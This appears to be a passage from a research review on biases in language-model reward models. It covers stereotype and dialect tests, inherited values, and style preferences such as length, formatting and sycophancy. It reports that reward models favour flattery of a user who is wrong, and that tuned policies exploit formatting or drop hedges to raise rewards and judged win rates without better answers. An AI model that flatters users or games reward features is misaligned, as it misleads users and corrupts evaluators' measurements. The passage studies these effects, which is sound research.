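The log-odds measure uses only the order of the two scores, so it can compare reward models with different scales. The average gap between "she" and "he" is 0.002 points for ArmoRM and 27 points for Eurus-RM-7B, almost entirely because their scales differ. But the measure also counts a tiny gap the same as a large one. It is therefore a better guide to best-of-N and DPO labelling than to PPO and GRPO, which also use the size of the gap.

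Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 preference-tuned policies, which they scored with the implicit reward from the DPO equation. They closely examined five of the dedicated models, choosing ones with RewardBench scores between 83.2 and 95.0 so that general incompetence could not explain a bad result. All five did well on tests with labelled right answers. They preferred the safe answer in 84% to 92% of pairs from a safety dataset, and the action that follows a social norm in 88% to 95% of pairs from a set of moral stories, although the prompt never stated the norm.

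### Totals near zero that hide opposite tendencies

The table gives the log-odds of the anti-stereotype over the stereotype, in total and by type of stereotype.

| Reward model | RewardBench | All pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | −0.101 | −0.524 | −0.435 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | −0.037 | −0.560 | −0.315 | 0.289 | 0.416 |
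| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | −0.173 | −0.687 | −0.440 | 0.144 | 0.154 |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 0.373 | −0.083 | 0.094 | 0.718 | 0.693 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | −0.213 | −0.578 | −0.420 | 0.004 | 0.310 |

Skywork-8B looks neutral overall because it prefers the anti-stereotype in 49% of pairs, but that share is 36% for gender and 60% for religion. Four of the five reward models clearly prefer stereotypes about gender and profession, and four clearly avoid stereotypes about race. The religion results are less certain because there are only 78 pairs, and only InternLM2-7B's 95% interval excludes zero.

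The total also depends on how many items of each type StereoSet contains. Gender accounts for 242 of the 2,123 pairs, so even a strong gender preference has little effect on the total.

Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly prefer the gender stereotype, 12 significantly prefer the occupational stereotype, and none prefers the opposite in either case. On race, seven prefer the stereotype, seven prefer the opposite, and two show no clear preference.

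Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotyping but not gender and occupational stereotyping. Another possible explanation is that the reward models merely learned to penalize insults. Such a model would give a low score to "He came here illegally", which is an accusation as well as a stereotype, but would miss stereotypes about women or accountants, which are probably milder on average. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. If the second is right, the good results on race are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem.

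### Two gender tests that disagree

ArmoRM shows the least gender bias of the five reward models on WinoGender, scoring "she" above "he" in 51% of pairs (a log-odds of 0.033). But on StereoSet it has the strongest preference for gender stereotypes, choosing them in about two-thirds of the gender pairs.

The tests measure different things. WinoGender's total compares women with men across all occupations, so a reward model that scored "he" higher for surgeons and "she" higher for nurses could still get a total of zero. Such cancelling probably doesn't explain ArmoRM's result, because its pronoun gaps are so small that re-running identical inputs in different batch sizes can reverse them. ArmoRM seems to give nearly the same score whichever pronoun a sentence uses, while still scoring sentences higher when they describe men and women in stereotypical ways.

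Other reward models do react to the pronoun, but not in a consistent direction. "She" scores higher in 27% of pairs with Skywork-8B, 60% with InternLM2-7B and 65% with Eurus-RM-7B. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, six lean male, four lean female and six show no clear preference. Three of the six with no clear preference significantly prefer gender stereotypes on StereoSet, so passing one gender test is poor evidence of passing the other.

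### Avoiding stereotypes by choosing irrelevant text

StereoSet's irrelevant continuations test whether a reward model follows the context. A model that does should rank "He came here illegally", which is unpleasant but relevant, above "The knee was bruised", which has nothing to do with the prompt. Four of the five reward models rank the relevant sentence higher in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes best, ranks the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs.

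Its preference is only partly about stereotypes, since the model also slightly prefers irrelevant sentences to anti-stereotypical ones of the same length. OffsetBias-8B, a reward model trained on data meant to make graders less biased, avoids racial and religious stereotypes more strongly than any other high-ranked model, and it prefers the irrelevant sentence to the stereotypical one in 69% of pairs. Across the 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoid stereotypes more strongly tend to have a weaker preference for relevant text (a correlation of 0.63).

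Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn that such a reward model would push relevant answers down the ranking in best-of-N, but their follow-up suggests this is less likely in ordinary chat. The original prompts contain only a sentence to continue, with no instruction. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added a request to continue the text with one more sentence, InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant sentence in only 13% of pairs. Its general avoidance of stereotypes also disappeared, going from 0.373 to −0.220. They ran this check only on the five main reward models, so it is unknown whether OffsetBias-8B would change in the same way.

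Prompt wording affected other results too. With an instruction in the prompt, Skywork-8B's preference for "he" shrank from −1.012 to −0.440, and ArmoRM developed one (−0.354). The largest change was in a test of everyday moral judgment, where INF-ORM-70B ranked the acceptable action first in 39% of properly matched pairs under the original prompt and in 99.6% under a clearer one. The StereoSet results by type were more stable. Clear preferences on gender, profession and race kept their direction, although 13% to 23% of individual verdicts changed.

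### What benchmark rank predicts

The table shows how RewardBench scores, which are available for 24 of the 27 models, correlate with the social measures. A positive value means higher-ranked models do better, except in the last row, where it would mean a larger preference for one pronoun.

| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral and ethical tests | 0.80 | 0.48 |
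| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Size of pronoun preference | −0.09 | −0.27 |

Neither gender measure correlates significantly with rank. The correlation of −0.37 mostly reflects the mix of model types, because the preference-tuned policies have gender scores near zero, while the dedicated reward models score the stereotype higher at every rank.

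The correlations for race and religion are significant, but they come from differences between families of base models. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared each model with the average of its family, both correlations fell to about zero. Without the four Llama-3 models, the correlations across the remaining 20 were 0.34 and 0.39, and neither was significant. At least in this sample, a developer choosing between two reward models built on the same family can't learn anything about stereotypes from their ranks.

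*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared eight leading reward models on a dataset built from the metadata of research papers. It found unfairness between groups in various kinds of models, and suggests that better-performing models tend to be fairer. Eight models are too few to tell whether this correlation comes from their base models.

### Values that come from the base model

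A reward model starts as a language model, and training on preference pairs changes it only partly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured what remains of the original language model in ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer and requires no sampling.

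The researchers summarised thousands of scores using word lists from psychology. "Agency" words concern individual goals (success, skills, freedom), and "communion" words concern relationships (love, friends, family). Across 27 positive phrasings of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based reward models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based ones. Two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data scored "Love" (Gemma) and "Freedom" (Llama) highest.

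The same contrast appears in the language models before any reward training, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the purely pretrained ones. Christian and colleagues show this by applying the DPO equation to two models that have nothing to do with each other. If Llama were a tuned version of Gemma, the reward that produced it would be, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)}$$

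The highest values of this log-ratio go mostly to tokens that neither model would ever write, such as one with a probability of one in a million under one model and one in a trillion under the other. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. By this measure, "Freedom" is the token that most distinguishes the 3-billion-parameter Llama from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, while "Love" ranks second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

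To test how far preference data can reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma reward models, Christian and colleagues trained both with identical data and settings. On the Skywork pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the run, then persisted. Replacing the Skywork pairs with another dataset made little difference, but the number of pairs mattered more. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to bring the Llama and Gemma reward models close together. The Skywork and UltraFeedback datasets are both smaller than that.

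Training on 100,000 preference pairs did not close the gap between a Qwen-based reward model and either of the others. Two published reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

One-word answers are much shorter than the paragraphs that reward models normally judge, so the findings may not hold for longer text. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which slightly eases this concern. Christian and colleagues also did not tune a policy with any of these reward models, so the effect on finished assistants remains a prediction.

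The tuning objective supports the prediction, because the optimal policy combines the reference model's preferences with the reward model's. Suppose the reference model gives "freedom" twice the probability of "love", and the reward model has inherited a preference that scores "freedom" 0.1 points higher. At beta 0.1, the optimal policy gives "freedom" 5.4 times the probability of "love". If the reward model had inherited the opposite preference, the ratio would be 0.74. Malik and colleagues' advice to build a PPO reward model from the policy's own family is sound for task scores, but it also makes the reference and reward models more likely to share the same preferences.

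### Lower accuracy on African American Language

Social bias can also mean that a model works less well for some groups. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models judge answers in African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, as well as they judge answers in what the paper calls White Mainstream English. They translated the prompts and answers of 1,843 RewardBench items without code into African American Language, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked and keeping the correct choice in each item the same.

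All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated items, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was significant for 12 of them. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model ranked the refusal first in mainstream English, but after translation it preferred the answer that gave out the number. Reward models that were more accurate on the original items did not have smaller drops (the correlation is only about 0.16 in Mire and colleagues' published figures).

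The reward models also scored answers lower when they were translated into African American Language. All 17 models preferred an answer in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. The quality of the translations is a serious problem for these results, because a reward model may be penalising odd spelling rather than the dialect. Checkers rated the text produced by the spelling rules 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated answer contains the word "uploat". Comparing the translations with equally odd mainstream English would show how much of the effect comes from the dialect.

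Results on 2,365 human-written texts suggest that the measured preference for mainstream English over African American Language could shrink considerably. Six reward models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American Language version, and two showed no clear preference. These results aren't conclusive either, because most of the texts were social media posts without a prompt, which reward models rarely see. The accuracy result is stronger because both answers in each pair were translated the same way.

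### Whose opinions reward models share

Many questions have no right answer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models with people's answers to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions, and with the ratings in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and participants from many countries. Elle used a softmax to turn the reward scores for the possible answers into percentages, then measured how close those percentages were to each demographic group's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

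Agreement with respondents varied more between reward models than between groups of people. On PRISM, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model. But the order of the groups by agreement was similar across the seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and less with some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

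Part of this may be an artefact of the softmax. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to "yes" and "no", the softmax converts them to about 50% each. The model's agreement is then about 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45 and about 0.60 with a group that splits 90 to 10, whichever answer each group favours. Reward models with narrow score ranges would therefore look broadly representative, and all of them would seem to represent groups with divided opinions well. This would be consistent with the poor results for people with strong political views.

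Elle also tried three ways of telling the reward models which group to answer for, but found no reliable improvement. On StereoSet, two of the seven models preferred stereotypes, and UltraRM did so for every group tested. Among the 27 models in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's separate study, UltraRM also had the strongest overall preference for stereotypes. This supports Elle's result, though both studies used the same test. Most of Elle's data date from 2024, and the seven reward models are older.

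In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared answers in pairs instead of using the softmax. PRISM's participants had scored several answers to their own prompts, so the team could count how often a reward model agreed with a participant about which of two answers was better. They did this for nine reward models and nine attributes. The gap for an attribute is the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates among its groups. The last column of the table averages their published gaps over all nine attributes.

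| Reward model | Size | Gender gap | Ethnicity gap | Religion gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2 | 2B | 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2 | 3B | 1.1 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5 | 7B | 1.0 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 |
| Eurus-RM | 7B | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 1.9 | 6.2 | 14.9 | 6.4 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 2.3 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8B | 0.8 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
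| Tülu 2.5 | 13B | 5.6 | 6.9 | 14.7 | 6.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27B | 2.7 | 3.5 | 16.1 | 5.0 |

Differences by religion, ethnicity and location were the most consistent. The gap between the best and worst groups grows when there are more groups or the groups are smaller, so a large gap is not always meaningful. For example, the 10.1-point religion gap for RISE-Judge is not significant. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a group could have a low agreement rate because its members asked about harder topics. RM-Mistral and Eurus-RM are both built on Mistral 7B but have different gaps, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' preference data.

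In a second experiment, language models such as GPT-4o answered controversial questions as a member of each demographic group, and reward models scored the answers. Non-religious answers scored higher on average (−6.33) than those written for any religion (−6.74 for Jewish and −7.23 for Buddhist answers, for example), and non-binary answers scored lower than male or female ones. These scores reflect how reward models rate GPT-4o's impressions of people, which may be caricatures.

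### Size is no better a guide than rank

Li and colleagues write that larger reward models tend to be fairer, but warn that differences in training data could explain this. Their averages give little support for such a trend. A 7B reward model has the smallest average gap, the 13B model has the largest, and the correlation between size and average gap across all nine models is only about −0.1.

Reward models of different sizes can have similar stereotype preferences. INF-ORM-70B prefers gender stereotypes about as strongly as Skywork-8B, which is trained on related data, and InternLM2's 20B and 7B reward models have almost the same StereoSet total (0.35 and 0.37). Models of the same size can also differ. Two 70B reward models in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's pool descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, one through Meta's instruction-tuned version and the other through Tülu 3. The first scores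 "she" higher in 40% of WinoGender pairs, and the second in 77%. They differ only in their training after pretraining, so the base model does not fully determine these preferences.

A developer who cares about a particular bias therefore has to test the candidate reward models for it, by category and with prompts worded like the ones the policy will answer. None of these studies tuned a policy with the reward models it tested, so finding no bias in a reward model is only a reason for optimism about the tuned model.

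### Disagreement about what "unbiased" means

Testing also requires a target, and the studies don't share one. Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat a preference for anti-stereotypes as a good result. OffsetBias-8B scores the anti-stereotype higher in 70% of race pairs, which is better than 50% if the aim is to counteract stereotypes in the policy but worse if the aim is neutrality. There is no agreed target for how a reward model should score "love" against "freedom".

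Mire and colleagues consider it harmful that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. They also cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. They conclude that speakers of the dialect should decide whether chatbots use it, and add that these speakers differ among themselves.

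When groups have different preferences, a reward model may be unable to agree equally with all of them. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer the first of two answers. Whichever answer the reward model ranks higher, it will agree with 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Such differences can cancel over many pairs, but on this pair the model can agree equally with both groups, on average, only if it picks each answer half the time at random.

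To reduce differences between groups, Li and colleagues fine-tuned reward models to give equal scores to answers written for different groups, with a penalty for moving too far from the original parameters. For a 3B Llama-based reward model, the average gap between groups fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the average score over four RewardBench categories also fell, from 90.9 to 82.3. Some of the narrowing may come from that loss of accuracy, because a reward model that guessed at random would agree equally often with every group.

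## Preferences for length, formatting and agreement, and how they reach tuned models

Tests of social bias compare two answers that differ in the group they mention. Researchers test for style bias the same way, using answers that differ in a surface feature such as length or the use of lists. For formatting, they have also traced the bias from the preference data to the tuned model's answers.

### Changing one feature at a time

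Long answers often contain more information than short ones, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that, ideally, only one feature changed. The paper tested five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

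A rewrite can also make unrequested changes, such as fixing a clumsy sentence. A protocol called RATE handles this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o first adds the feature to the original answer, then rewrites the result to remove it. RATE compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites, and doesn't use the original's score, because both rewrites contain GPT-4o's incidental changes.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for 100 questions per feature and had three people compare each pair. Let $y_i^+$ be the version with the feature and $y_i^-$ the version without it, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people chose $y_i^+$ and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

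$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\big], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\big] - h_i\Big|$$

Skew is how often the reward model prefers the version with the feature. The target is how often people prefer it, which may not be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the reward model and the human majority disagree. A reward model can match people on skew and still have high miscalibration if, for example, it picks the flattering version as often as they do but on different questions.

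### Reward models compared with people

The four reward models tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained all of them on the Skywork pairs. On average, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. They disagreed in only 12.6% of pairs on structure, where the reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and people usually preferred it too.

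On sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs. Much of that disagreement may be noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement among the three voters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Random votes would average 75% on this measure, and the actual votes averaged 74% on sycophancy and 72% on length. The majority's choice on any single sycophancy or length pair therefore means little, although the overall rate of 33.7% for longer answers is more reliable. Agreement was highest on vagueness (86%), but three of the researchers cast those votes.

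Part of the bias comes from the training pairs. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate such small imbalances. This explanation fits jargon well but not length, because the training labels did not favour longer answers any more than people did on the rewritten pairs. The preference for length must come partly from another source, perhaps the base model or features that tend to accompany length.

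To weaken the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on counter-examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer as it was. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
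|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores barely changed. But miscalibration clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The counter-examples always put the feature in the losing answer, so they train the reward model to penalise it rather than ignore it. That helps where the reward model favoured the feature too strongly, but its preference for structure already matched people's.

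### Five newer tests, with right and wrong answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers, which makes it possible to see when a style preference outweighs correctness. The models were three from the Skywork-V2 series, one that Malik and colleagues had trained (AllenAI-Llama-8B), and an older, weaker one based on DeBERTa.

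The length test measured how often each reward model preferred a correct GSM8K solution to an incorrect one, first when the correct solution was about 170 words long and then when it was padded to about 480. The overconfidence test opened the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In the sycophancy test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right.

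| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Points lost when correct answer hedges | Agrees with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

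DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards longer solutions. The four newer reward models are biased towards shorter ones, and often prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove length bias. However, only the padded solutions were rewrites, and without RATE's second rewrite, some of the drop may reflect other traces of rewriting.

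The reward models penalised hedging even when the answer was wrong and doubt was appropriate. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the confident version in only 0.7% of pairs. Its accuracy also differed by 24 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last when a mathematics question listed the options in a sentence.

### Which biases a linear correction removes

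Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias without retraining, by editing the internal state $h$ from which the reward model's last layer computes the score. They averaged $h$ over answers with the feature and over answers without it, then scaled the difference between the averages to length one. The result is a direction $p$ that stands for the feature. The correction deletes whatever part of $h$ lies along that direction:

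$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the last layer is linear with weights $w$, the score changes by $-(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$, so the correction removes a bonus or penalty proportional to how strongly the internal state encodes the feature.

This worked well for length and hedging. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the average drop from hedging shrank to less than two points in every newer reward model. Order effects shrank in some models but not in others. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. But when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to GSM8K questions, the length correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy with the other four changed by no more than 0.2 points.

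Sycophancy was harder to correct. With Skywork-Qwen-8B on one set of questions, the correction cut agreement with wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the reward model would otherwise have got wrong, it also cut how often a correct suggestion from the user helped, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Deleting the direction for agreement removes useful agreement along with harmful agreement because the model's internal state looks much the same whether the user is right or wrong. A linear classifier trained to tell the two cases apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

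How much sycophancy a reward model adds to the policy depends on more than the average score of sycophantic answers. At the optimum of the tuning objective, their odds against answers that correct the user change by the factor

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid y \text{ sycophantic}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid y \text{ corrective}\big]}$$

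*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests open reward models with this kind of comparison. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, especially when beta is small. A few high-scoring flattering answers can therefore make the policy more sycophantic, even if flattering answers score lower on average.

### Pairing a policy with a reward model that likes its style

The last bias that Fein and colleagues tested is a preference for text that sounds like a particular language model. They took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten language models. An answer counts as typical of a model if that model gives it a higher probability, relative to its length, than the others do. They then correlated typicality with reward.

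The correlations between reward scores and the styles of particular models averaged only about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models' scores correlated most strongly with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.18 to 0.37). The reward models did not consistently favour their own base models. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores correlated at 0.17 with the style of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and at 0.06 with that of its base model, Qwen3-8B. Some of the correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may reflect quality rather than style, since answers typical of that model may be better. Fein and colleagues expect a linear correction to fail here as well, because style is entangled with content and varies from prompt to prompt.

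A policy may earn inflated rewards from a reward model that scores its style highly. This bonus would cancel out in training if every answer to a prompt received it equally, but it is probably largest for the answers most typical of that style. A policy that already writes in the style would then learn to repeat its usual phrasing, and any other policy would learn to imitate it. In either case the reward would rise without any improvement in content, so a developer can't use reward scores to decide which policy and reward model work best together.

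Fein and colleagues suggest that this bias may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better PPO results when the reward model and the policy shared a lineage. Inflated rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Malik and colleagues compared the tuned models on benchmark tasks. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy, so the effect of style matching on training is still unmeasured.

### From a few hundred pairs to the tuned model's answers

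Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced formatting biases from preference data through reward models to tuned models. They removed every pair containing lists or bold text from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. They then tested it on 200 answers with lists, each paired with a copy without the list formatting. The reward model scored the list version higher in 51.0% of pairs, which is close to neutral.

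They then added training pairs of the same kind, with the list version as the chosen answer. When these made up 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, a few hundred pairs, it reached 77.5%, and doubling that amount added only two percentage points. For bold text, a 0.7% share raised the preference from 57.5% to 88.0%. So few pairs were probably enough because the two answers in each pair differed only in formatting and the filtered data contained no counterexamples. In ordinary preference data, where formatted answers sometimes lose, the same number of pairs would probably have less effect.

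For most of the tuning experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a more biased reward model, trained with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. Best-of-N with this reward model raised the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%, and the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%. If the reward model had always preferred an answer with a list to one without, choosing the better of just two answers would have raised the share with lists to 82%, so other qualities must have decided most of the choices.

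Training had a larger effect. The next runs started from a Llama 3 8B model that had not been preference-tuned and rarely used bold text. Offline DPO used all 60,000 prompts at once, and online DPO used the same prompts in three rounds. The win rate is AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Judged win rate | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (code) |
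|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 30.0% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 30.6% | 64.0% |

Online DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of a list by about 3.4. After one round on 20,000 prompts, its policy already used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after all 60,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that an online method keeps generating new answers and so finds the features that the reward model scores highly. They also replaced the reference model after each round, so the KL penalty in later rounds did not keep the policy close to its original style.

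The added pairs weren't necessary for this outcome. Zhang and colleagues also measured two models that other developers had tuned from the same starting point with their own reward models. One used lists in 49% of its answers and bold text in 42%, and the other used lists in 57% and bold text in 8%. In examples from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO on labels from an unmodified reward model also gave Gemma 2 and Llama 3 longer answers with more bold text and more paragraph breaks.

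### Repairs that move the bias elsewhere

A repair that works on fixed answers can still fail once a policy trains against the repaired reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting a penalty for every token:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

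They trained the policy four times at each of three values of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and 8). The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test in which it writes its own answers. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before tuning.

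Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that when a repair blocks one way to raise the score, training shifts the policy towards another. The explanation is plausible for this reward model, which also penalised hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Hedges add tokens, so dropping them both raises the reward model's score and reduces the length penalty. But accuracy may have fallen simply because very short answers leave the policy less room to work through a question.

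The problem is hard to detect in advance. A correction like the linear one removes the score's measured dependence on length in a particular set of answers, so a test on similar answers will almost automatically show success. But the tuned policy writes different answers, in which length and confidence may be related in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no evaluation score based only on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or lowers true quality. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with the evidence needed to make that distinction. They recommend trying a repair on at least two policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

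OffsetBias-8B may be an example. Its developers fine-tuned an existing reward model, FsfairX, to reduce several biases, but not formatting bias. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its preference for bold text was weaker than FsfairX's (77.5% against 95.5%), but its preference for lists was stronger (84% against 68.5%).

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the reward model by having it learn a separate score that absorbs the effect of formatting. This reduced the preferences for bold text and lists from about 90% to between 50% and 53%, with little change on RewardBench. Deleting all formatted pairs also removed the bias, but discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. They did not tune a policy with the repaired reward model.

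### Win rates that reward the same features

Style bias also affects how developers measure success. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time, counting ties as half. A policy that learns from its reward model to use bold text can therefore win more comparisons without giving better answers. The benchmark's length control doesn't adjust for formatting.

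In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a problem about the length of a shadow and chose the more rigorous one. When the researchers added bold text to the other solution and changed nothing else, GPT-4 chose that one instead. Language-model judges can also reward flattery. The three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

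In the PPO run, the judged win rate rose from 10.2% to 28.8%, but scores on tests with fixed answers, where style does not count, improved little or fell. The GSM8K score fell from 76.9% to 73.6%, while the scores on MATH and HumanEval rose by less than a point. Online DPO produced more formatting and also raised the GSM8K score, so formatting does not have to come at the expense of correctness. The table does not show how much of the higher win rate comes from formatting, because tuning may also have made the answers more helpful in ways that mathematics and coding tests do not measure. Judging the same answers again with the formatting removed would help to separate the two effects.

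The same bias may help explain why Meng and colleagues found that ArmoRM's labels improved judged win rates much more consistently than test scores. ArmoRM preferred the bold version in 98% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, so it shares at least one strong preference with the AlpacaEval judge.

### Features that people like too

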